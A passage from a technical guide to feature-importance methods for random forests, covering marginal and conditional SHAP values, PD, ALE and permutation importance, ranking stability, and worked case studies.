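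Lundberg and colleagues intended the path version to account for dependence between predictors, but it does this poorly. Aas and colleagues compared it with Kernel SHAP, which works with any model and treats the predictors as independent. In a simulation with ten skewed, dependent predictors and boosted trees, the mean absolute error was 1.18 for both methods, against 0.20 for the best method that modelled the dependence. An analyst who uses TreeSHAP should report which version produced the values. In the Python package shap, the feature_perturbation setting selects the version.

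Explaining a forest's prediction takes a lot of computation because the trees are deep. In the path version, the computation grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves times the squared depth. The version that uses a background sample replaces the squared depth with the number of background rows. At a depth of 20, the squared depth is 400, so the path version has no clear advantage over a background sample of a few hundred rows. *Elucidating the Grey Atmosphere* (2025), which explains a forest that predicts the density of the upper atmosphere, uses a faster parallel implementation for this reason.

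### Credit for an unused predictor

The background version draws the unknown predictors from their marginal distribution, so it computes *marginal SHAP values*. *Conditional SHAP values* draw them from their distribution given the known predictors. The two can differ when a function ignores one of its inputs. Let f(x1, x2) = x1, where X1 and X2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and let the case be x1 = x2 = 1.

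| Known predictors | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal SHAP values are 1 for X1 and 0 for X2. In the conditional version, knowing that x2 = 1 raises the expected value of X1 to 0.9. X1 therefore gets ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0.9) = 0.55, and X2 gets ½ × (0.9 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.45. Both pairs sum to 1, as they must, but the conditional version gives X2 nearly half the credit even though the function never uses it.

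Conditional values can also be surprising when the function uses both predictors. If f = x1 + x2 and the case is x1 = 1, x2 = 0, the marginal values are 1 and 0, while the conditional values are 1.45 and −0.45. The conditional value for x2 is negative because 0, though average for x2 overall, is low for a row with x1 = 1.

### Faithful to the model or to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal values with a causal argument. The inputs of a fitted model cause its output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, an analyst should set it and leave the others alone, so that they keep their ordinary joint distribution. Setting X2 in f = x1 does not change the output. With conditional expectations, X2 can still receive a nonzero value, because the Shapley formula guarantees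 zero only for a predictor that never changes v, and conditioning makes v depend on X2 even though f does not.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. Seven of its ten predictors had a coefficient of zero, yet all seven received non-zero conditional values. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden predictor. They also show that conditional values are hard to estimate. If no other row in the table shares any of the case's exact values, conditioning on any predictor leaves only the case itself, and every predictor gets an equal share whatever the function. Averaging over similar rows avoids this, but the result then depends on how similar the rows must be.

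The argument for conditional values is that many of the hybrid rows could not exist. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested the effect of such rows on explanations of an isolation forest, a relative of the random forest that detects outliers. In their simulated data, 20 predictors normally agreed with one another, but in the outliers the first five disagreed with the rest. Although the forest classified every row correctly, marginal values failed to rank those five predictors as the top five for a quarter of the outliers when the noise was low, and for two-thirds when it was high. Conditional values made far fewer errors. The marginal values failed because mixing two normal rows often produces a hybrid that looks like an outlier.

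Frye and colleagues also use fairness to argue against relying on marginal values. They trained a neural network to predict high incomes, then adjusted it to reduce its dependence on the sex column. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the marginal value of sex fell to zero, while the conditional values barely changed. A company could use this adjustment to hide a bias that remains in its predictions. However, an auditor could not rely on conditional values alone, because they can give credit to sex even when a model has never used the column. Marginal values are better for checking whether the model uses the column, and conditional values for checking whether its predictions carry information about sex.

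In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) use two examples to show when marginal SHAP values work better and when conditional ones do. The first is a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's predictors by SHAP value and replaced them one by one with the average, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. In the second, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Marginal values were therefore zero for any causal genes it dropped, and more of the 40 could be identified from conditional values.

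Several of these tests judged accuracy by a standard that already favored one method. For a linear model, the marginal value is the coefficient times the distance from the mean, which is also how much the prediction changes when the mean replaces the actual value, so marginal values were bound to do best on the loan test. Janzing and colleagues treat the same product as the true value in their experiments. Aas and colleagues, by contrast, found that marginal values were less accurate than their own estimates once the correlation exceeded 0.05, but they measured accuracy against the true conditional values. The isolation forest test is more informative because the data determined which predictors made a row an outlier.

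For a random forest, the choice of version can matter less than f = x1 suggests. When Chen and colleagues replaced the sparse model with one that shares weight among correlated genes, the marginal values also spread credit among those genes. Forests share weight among correlated predictors too. In the masking example, where the forest in effect computes 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2, both versions give each predictor 0.5 when x1 = x2 = 1. The marginal values accurately describe the forest, but they still credit a predictor that has no influence on the response.

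*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting the background version of TreeSHAP by default and discussing conditional values when the correlation is structural, for example when one column is a function of another. That is sensible for a forest in use, as long as the hybrid rows are not too unrealistic. For conditional values, *shapr* (2025) describes an R and Python package with several estimators, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates them with large models already trained on many tables.

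### A contribution of 448 to a prediction of 6

Borgonovo and colleagues show how badly hybrid rows can distort marginal values. For house 63 in the Boston housing data, their linear regression with interactions predicted a value of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), and the actual value was 8.8. The property tax rate had a SHAP value of 448 for this house. The average house is worth about 22.5, so all the contributions must sum to about −16.5, which means the other predictors had to contribute about −465. One of the hybrid rows used in the calculation had a predicted value of around −1,000.

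A regression forest cannot produce such numbers. Its predictions stay between the smallest and largest training responses, which are 5 and 50 in these data. Every v(S) is an average of predictions, so it also lies between 5 and 50, and revealing one more predictor can change it by at most 45. A SHAP value is a weighted average of such changes, so it cannot exceed 45 in absolute value. For predicted probabilities, the limit is 1.

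The forest's SHAP values can still be wrong within those limits. Suppose that y = X1 plus noise, that X2 is a strongly correlated proxy, and that both are uniform between 0 and 1. For the case x1 = x2 = 0.1, a perfect model gives X1 a SHAP value of −0.4 and X2 a value of 0. The forest predicts too high a value for hybrid rows with a low X1 and a high X2, and too low a value for those with a high X1 and a low X2. Say its expected prediction is 0.2 instead of 0.1 when only X1 is known, and 0.4 instead of 0.5 when only X2 is known. X1 then gets −0.3 and X2 gets −0.1. The total is still −0.4, so checking the sum will not reveal the error.

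### From single cases to a ranking

Analysts often compute SHAP values for many rows and rank the predictors by their average absolute value. They use absolute values because positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel, as Zhu and Apley point out. For the running example, the average absolute marginal SHAP values are about 0.80 for X1, 0.80 for X2 and 0.40 for X3. These averages measure how far each predictor typically moves a prediction from the average prediction, in the units of the response.

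This average does not distinguish rare, large effects from common, small ones. A predictor that changes one prediction in 500 by 10,000 gets the same score as one that changes every prediction by 20. Plotting the individual values shows the difference. Lundberg and colleagues recommend such plots for finding risk factors that are rare but severe.

Unlike permutation importance, this SHAP ranking does not use the responses. A predictor that changes the predictions a lot therefore gets a high score even if it makes them worse, as happened with the noise columns in the boosted model of Molnar and colleagues. SHAP rankings reflect what the forest uses, so they are a risky basis for selecting predictors, although *RoSHAP* (2026) describes keeping those with the highest average absolute SHAP values as the typical SHAP selection method.

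Masking affects SHAP rankings less than permutation importance rankings. In the earlier example, each of the ten identical copies has a hundredth of the original permutation score but a tenth of the original SHAP score. Adding up the copies' SHAP values within each row recovers the whole contribution. Aas and colleagues recommend presenting correlated predictors as groups for a similar reason, since individually they might all fall outside the top ten.

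Conditional and marginal Shapley values give different importance scores. For f = x1 and a correlation of 0.9 between X1 and X2, formulas from Zhu and Apley give an average squared conditional value of 0.39 for X1 and 0.20 for X2, which the model doesn't use. The corresponding marginal scores are 1 and 0.

Explaining a forest on its own training rows adds another bias, similar to that of impurity importance. Irrelevant predictors, especially those with many distinct values, receive credit in the SHAP values for helping the forest reproduce memorised responses. In the simulations of *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019), SHAP's bias in selecting predictors grew with tree depth. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) also describes SHAP values as prone to overfitting the training data, and both papers base their corrections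 on out-of-bag observations. Computing the values on new rows is probably not enough, because the forest's predictions there still depend on the noise it fitted, and absolute SHAP values cannot cancel out the way positive and negative errors do in permutation importance.

Recent work has also tested how stable SHAP rankings are, mainly with boosted trees. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared rankings from boosted models trained with 50 random seeds on 20 predictors in four correlated groups. At a correlation of 0.9, two predictors from the same group changed order in 48% of the pairs of seeds, compared with less than 2% for predictors from different groups. Correlation alone was not enough to cause this. In breast cancer data, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance changed order in 48% of pairs, while two with a correlation of 0.82 and clearly different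 importance did so in only 2%.

SHAP rankings should be more stable for a forest than for a boosted model. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) traces part of the instability in boosting to the way each tree builds on the results of the previous ones, so an early, arbitrary choice between two correlated predictors carries over to later trees. A forest grows its trees independently and averages hundreds of such choices. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, averaging the SHAP values of 25 boosted models had a similar effect, cutting swaps within groups to below 1%. Retraining a forest with a few different seeds and comparing the SHAP rankings is an easy way to check whether the order of two correlated predictors is meaningful.

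## Choosing methods and checking the result

It is safer to start with the question to be answered, because it rules out most of the methods before anything is computed. Most forest software can print an importance ranking with one command, which makes it tempting to start there and decide afterwards what the ranking means.

### An order of work

1. State the question in one sentence. "Which measurements could the clinic stop taking?" is about the information in the data, while "Which measurements does this forest respond to?" is about one fitted function.
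2. Check the forest's accuracy on out-of-bag or held-out rows. If several rows belong to the same patient or firm, hold out whole patients or firms.
3. Check how well the other predictors determine each predictor, and write down any formula that links columns. The TRIP test can then show whether shuffling really sends rows far from the training data.
4. Choose a method from the table below.
5. Refit the forest with new seeds and new samples, and see whether the answer changes.
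6. Report the result with the forest's accuracy, the rows behind the calculation, the software's definition of the score, the number of trees and the spread across refits.

If step 3 shows little dependence, permutation importance and PD are enough for most purposes. If it shows strong dependence, the choice of method depends on the answer to step 1. Someone who wants to delete columns needs drop-and-refit importance or Sobol-MDA. To see how strongly the forest responds to a predictor, one can use the variance of that predictor's ALE curve, and the curve itself shows the shape of the response.

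The costs in the table are for 10,000 rows and 20 predictors, with ten shuffles per predictor and a grid of 50 points.

| Method | Question answered | Quantity estimated | With correlated predictors | With interactions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | How much does this forest's accuracy depend on the predictor? | Rise in error after shuffling | Extrapolates; near-copies split the score | Counts an interaction for every predictor in it | 2 million predictions |
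| Conditional permutation importance | What does the predictor add, for this forest, to the others? | Rise in error with new values that fit the row | Little extrapolation; low if others can replace it | Counts interactions | 2 million predictions and 20 regressions |
| Drop-and-refit importance | How much accuracy would a new forest lose? | Rise in error after retraining | No artificial rows; low if others can replace it | Counts what the others cannot supply | 20 new forests |
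| Sobol-MDA | The same, without retraining | Share of variance lost | As for drop-and-refit | As for drop-and-refit | Extra passes through the trees |
| PD | How does the average prediction change with the predictor? | Average prediction with one value set in every row | Extrapolates, most at the ends | Averages them, so opposite effects cancel | 10 million predictions |
| ICE curves | How would one row's prediction change? | One row's prediction along the grid | Extrapolates away from the row's own value | Shows them as curves of different shape | None beyond PD |
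| ALE | How does the prediction respond to small changes, among rows that have that value? | Accumulated average changes | Little extrapolation | Shape also depends on the correlation | 400,000 predictions |
| SHAP values | Why does this prediction differ from the average? | Shapley share of the gap | Extrapolates in hybrid rows | Splits them among the predictors | Grows with trees, leaves and background rows |

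### Working out the cost

With 20 predictors and 10,000 rows, permutation importance with 10 shuffles per predictor needs one baseline pass and 200 shuffled passes through the data, or 2.01 million predictions. PD with 50 grid values per predictor needs 20 × 50 × 10,000 = 10 million predictions. ALE needs two predictions per row for each predictor, or 400,000 in total. Drop-and-refit importance needs few predictions but requires fitting 20 new forests, each without one predictor.

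A forest's own out-of-bag procedure requires less computation than any of these. It shuffles each column once per tree and uses that tree to predict only the 37% of rows left out of its training sample, so the work equals about 20 × 0.37 × 10,000 = 74,000 predictions by the full forest. Computing PD on a random subset of 500 rows reduces its work to 500,000 predictions.

Two tasks can still take a lot of computation. The first is drawing PD maps for all 190 pairs of predictors, which would take 760 million predictions on a 20 by 20 grid, so it is better to look for interactions in the ICE curves first and map only a few pairs. The second is step 5, where repeating permutation importance for ten refitted forests takes ten forests and 20 million predictions, and repeating drop-and-refit importance ten times takes 210 forests.

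### A wage model with age and tenure

Bakirov, Del Prato and Zacchia (2026), in *TWICE*, modelled hourly wages in Portugal with boosted trees, using 3.4 million yearly records of about 750,000 workers. They tested the model on firms left out of training, where it reached an R² of 0.49, compared with about 0.42 for the best linear regression. They first drew PD curves, then added ALE curves for tenure, age and revenue per worker because predictors such as age and tenure are correlated, which makes PD extrapolate. Both methods show a small dip in predicted wages during the first months in a job and a rise afterwards. They attribute the dip to low-paid traineeships.

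Bakirov and colleagues' most surprising result is that predicted wages hardly change with firm size once the other predictors are fixed. This result comes from PD alone, although they describe firm size, productivity and capital intensity as highly collinear. The table also contains the logarithms of the number of workers, revenue and revenue per worker, and any two of these determine the third. According to the appendix, the calculation sets the number of workers to each grid value, fixes revenue per worker at its median, and leaves every other column unchanged. A firm's revenue therefore stays the same when the calculation raises its number of workers from 20 to 1,000. Revenue is a leading predictor in the wage model, so the calculation may miss the part of the size effect that revenue captures.

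ALE would not solve this, because it also changes one column at a time. When a formula links columns, the analyst has to change them together, here by raising size and revenue in proportion so that revenue per worker stays the same. The main text of the study describes another calculation, which fixes all the other predictors at their medians or most common values. This gives the curve for one typical worker instead of an average, and it has the same problem with revenue.

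### Telescope images with a built-in formula

Some telescopes detect gamma rays through the flashes of light that they cause in the atmosphere, and a classifier has to separate these flashes from the far more common ones caused by cosmic rays. Pagliaro and La Barbera (2026), in *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes*, explain how forests do this with measurements such as the size (total brightness), width and length of the image. Another predictor is its density, defined as

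density = log₁₀(size / (width × length)).

Shuffling density alone produces images whose density contradicts their other measurements, so the study uses drop-and-refit importance instead, which it calls ablation. Its performance measure is the share of gamma rays that the classifier keeps, divided by the square root of the share of background that it lets through. On simulated images from a single telescope, the forest scored 4.04, and removing width lowered the score by 1.03. Removing density lowered it by at most about 0.3, which the study attributes to density's redundancy.

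Width is redundant too, because the same formula gives it exactly from an image's size, length and density. An ideal model would therefore lose nothing without the width column. A forest splits on one column at a time and needs many splits to approximate the formula, so the loss of 1.03 at least partly measures how convenient the width column is for a forest. With several telescopes, the forest lost 1.44 without width, but a boosted model lost only 0.13 and depended much more on a measure of distance. Pagliaro and La Barbera conclude that analysts should compare models by retraining and not by built-in scores, but these conflicting rankings came from retraining.

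The results are preliminary and come from a single train-test split. The paper reports differences as small as 0.05 and treats some slightly negative scores as evidence that a predictor adds noise. Repeating the comparison with new seeds would show how large a difference can arise by chance. Removing width and density together would show how much the forest depends on the information they share.

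### Heart disease in 54 patients

Wright and colleagues use a forest that predicts heart disease to teach these methods to epidemiologists. They advise computing permutation importance on test data, mention conditional sampling as a possible remedy for unrealistic rows, and recommend ALE when predictors are correlated. In their data, older patients reach lower heart rates in a stress test, so PD at age 70 averages over heart rates that few 70-year-olds could reach.

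The PD and ALE curves for age nevertheless had similar shapes. The chapter gives two possible explanations: the correlated predictors may have similar effects on the disease and not interact strongly, or the forest may have failed to capture the correlation. The first explanation needs only the lack of interaction. PD and ALE would still agree if the running example were X1 − X2, where the two predictors have opposite effects. The chapter does not settle which explanation is right. Centred ICE curves for age would help, but the chapter shows ICE curves only for blood pressure.

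The number of patients is a larger concern. The forest was trained on 80% of the 270 patients, which leaves 54 for all the explanations. An ALE curve with ten intervals would have about five patients in each. Shuffling the leading predictor, the number of major blood vessels visible in an X-ray examination, raised the classification error by about 87%. If the forest had originally misclassified 8 of the 54 patients, that increase would mean about seven more errors. Another random split could easily change the order of the predictors ranked below the leading one.

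### Enough trees for a steady ranking

Two forests trained on the same data with different random seeds give different importance scores. *Hyperparameters and Tuning Strategies for Random Forest* (2018) suggests checking this by training several forests with the same number of trees and comparing their importance rankings.

Lange, Gültas and colleagues (2025), in *optRF*, did this for 45 genomic data sets, all with more predictors than rows. They trained ten forests on each data set and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all ten forests give identical scores and close to 0 if the scores have almost nothing in common. With 500 trees, the default in several R packages, the correlation averaged 0.95 for predictions but 0.38 for importance scores. They also selected the top 5% of predictors in each forest and counted how many appeared in all ten lists.

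| Data | Rows | Predictors | Trees | Agreement of scores | Selected by all ten forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize yield | 264 | 1,134 | 500 | 0.61 | 14% |
| Maize yield | 264 | 1,134 | 17,000 | 0.98 | 74% |
| Egg weight | 1,063 | 139,101 | 500 | 0.02 | 0% |
| Egg weight | 1,063 | 139,101 | 137,000 | 0.85 | 19% |

To avoid growing huge forests just to find the right size, Lange and colleagues measure the agreement s at five sizes between 250 and 2,000 trees and fit the curve

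s = 1 / (1 + (a/t)ᵇ),

where t is the number of trees and a is the number at which s reaches 0.5. The figures for both data sets in the table imply a value of b close to 1, which makes s/(1 − s) almost proportional to the number of trees. This is what averaging should produce, because the random part of a score's variance shrinks in proportion to 1/t. It also gives a quick estimate. If forests of 500 trees agree at 0.8, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Agreement of 0.95 needs a ratio of 19, so the forest needs about 500 × 19/4 ≈ 2,400 trees.

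The number of trees needed depends on the data as well as on the number of predictors. Of two wheat data sets with 11,089 predictors each, the one with 61 rows required 75,000 trees and the one with 759 rows required 9,000. The ranking becomes steady with fewer trees when there are a few strong predictors than when there are many weak ones. For a table with 10,000 rows and 20 predictors, a few thousand trees will probably be plenty.

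A stable out-of-bag error does not show that the importance ranking is stable. Porvatov, Dukhovny and Lange (2026), in *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?*, enlarge a forest in steps, typically by a factor of 1.5, until its out-of-bag score changes by less than a chosen tolerance, such as 0.1%. They point out that if two predictors are almost identical, the choice between them barely affects the predictions but determines which one gets the higher importance score. They therefore suggest tuning the forest for accuracy first, then keeping the other settings fixed and adding trees until the importance scores settle.

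### Intervals that include refitting

Adding trees does not remove the variation that comes from the data sample. Ten forests trained on the same table all fit its chance patterns, so they may produce the same ranking of features even when a new sample would produce a different one. *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021) proposes confidence intervals that account for this variation.

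The analyst draws a random subset of the rows, trains a forest on it, and computes the PD curve or importance scores on the remaining rows. After m repetitions, the average is the estimate. The usual standard error would divide the variance across repetitions by m, but this is too optimistic because the training sets overlap. The corrected version is

standard error = √[(1/m + n_test/n_train) × variance across repetitions].

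Suppose 15 forests, each trained on 80% of the rows, give a predictor an average importance of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Ignoring the overlap between training sets gives a 95% interval of 2 ± 0.11. The correction, with n_test/n_train = 0.25, widens it to 2 ± 0.24. If another predictor has an average importance of 1.8, the two importances are not clearly different.

These intervals cover random variation but not systematic error. The PD error for Heiß and colleagues' boosted trees was almost all bias, so refitting would have given a narrow interval around the wrong curve. Stable results are therefore a reason to trust a ranking only after the check for dependence.

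### Models that predict equally well

Even with unlimited data from the same population, many models could have almost the same accuracy. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much a predictor's importance can vary among them. They fix a class of models, keep every model whose error is within a small margin of a reference model's, and report the lowest and highest permutation importance in that set. A high minimum means that every accurate model in the class relies heavily on the predictor, while a minimum near zero means that at least one barely uses it.

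In the running example with noise of variance 1, suppose we allow models whose error is up to 5% above the minimum. The model 1.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 + 0.5·X3 just meets this limit, because X1 and X2 are so similar that moving a weight of 0.5 from X2 to X1 adds only 0.05 to the squared error. Swapping the weights of X1 and X2 gives a model with the same error, but the permutation importance of X1 falls from 4.35 to 0.55. X3 has no substitute, so changing its coefficient alone can only move its importance between about 0.28 and 0.72. Models that fit the data almost equally well can therefore disagree much more about the importance of X1 than about that of X3.

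Finding the true range for forests is difficult because nobody can list all the accurate ones. A rough substitute is to train forests with different seeds, leaf sizes and numbers of candidate predictors per split, discard those that predict noticeably worse, and report the range among the rest, though the true range will be wider. The number of candidates is worth varying because higher values tend to lower the importance of weak predictors, as *Hyperparameters and Tuning Strategies for Random Forest* notes from earlier work.

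### When methods disagree

When two methods give different results, the difference often reveals something about the data that neither method would show alone. If a predictor has high permutation importance but low drop-and-refit importance, as X1 does in the running example, the other predictors can replace it. The analyst should score the correlated predictors as a group and report both numbers.

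High permutation importance with a flat PD curve points to an interaction, which the ICE curves will show. In the example from Goldstein and colleagues, the slope of x2 changes sign depending on x3. The PD curves of x2 and x3 are both flat, yet each variable has a permutation importance of about 16.7, compared with about 0.03 for x1.

Apart from noise and the choice of intervals, PD and ALE curves differ in shape only if the fitted function contains an interaction between dependent predictors. That interaction may exist only in the forest, because of its errors in regions without data. To find out, the analyst can train a model that extrapolates differently, such as a spline model with pairwise interactions, and check that it predicts about as well. If the new model's PD curve is closer to the ALE curve, and the ALE curve barely changes, the forest's extrapolation probably caused the gap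 between the two curves. If both models show the same gap, the interaction is probably real, and a single curve is a poor summary of that predictor.

High average SHAP values with permutation importance near zero on new rows suggest overfitting.

Agreement between methods can also mislead. Permutation importance, PD and marginal SHAP values all combine a value from one row with the other columns of different rows. If the forest predicts badly for such combinations, all three can be wrong in the same direction. Agreement between permutation importance and a method that avoids these combinations, such as ALE, is better evidence than agreement with marginal SHAP values.

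### When a curve may be causal

Zhao and Hastie (2021), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that the formula for PD is the same as a standard formula for causal effects, known as back-door adjustment. Both set one variable to a value and average over the others as they are in the population. A PD curve therefore estimates the average effect of intervening on a predictor if two conditions hold:

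- The other predictors account for every common cause that links the predictor to the response.
- None of the other predictors is a consequence of the predictor itself.

The forest must also approximate the true mean response well at every combination of predictor values included in the average, which is doubtful when predictors are strongly correlated.

An analyst cannot verify the two conditions from the data alone. In the running example, suppose that X1 causes X2, so that raising X1 by one unit raises X2 by 0.9. The total effect on the response is 1.9, but the PD curve has a slope of 1 because it holds X2 fixed. If X2 instead causes X1, changing X1 does not change X2, and the total effect is 1, which matches the PD slope. Both cases produce the same table, so telling them apart requires knowledge of the subject.

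In a wage model, age affects tenure because older workers have had more time to stay in a job, so the PD curve for age leaves out whatever age contributes through tenure. The curve for tenure doesn't have this problem, but it may still reflect ability or motivation, which seldom appear in the data. Both raise wages and may also lengthen tenure. The flat curve for firm size in the Portuguese study raises the same issue as the age curve. If growth makes firms more productive, holding productivity fixed removes one way size could raise wages. Bakirov and colleagues describe their curves as summaries of the model, not causal effects.

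Importance scores are even harder to interpret causally. A ranking compares all the predictors at once, so the two conditions would have to hold for every one of them. If age affects tenure, the conditions fail for age. The scores also depend on each predictor's spread, so a drug dose that is the same for every patient scores zero however well the drug works.

A predictor can also score high because it is correlated with a cause missing from the model. Zhu and Apley illustrate this with scurvy among sailors. If citrus consumption were a model's only predictor, it would have a high importance score, and the model would have predicted well on past voyages. But boiled citrus juice did not protect sailors, because boiling destroys the vitamin C that prevents the disease. Zhu and Apley suggest using high scores to choose which predictors to study next, for example in an experiment.
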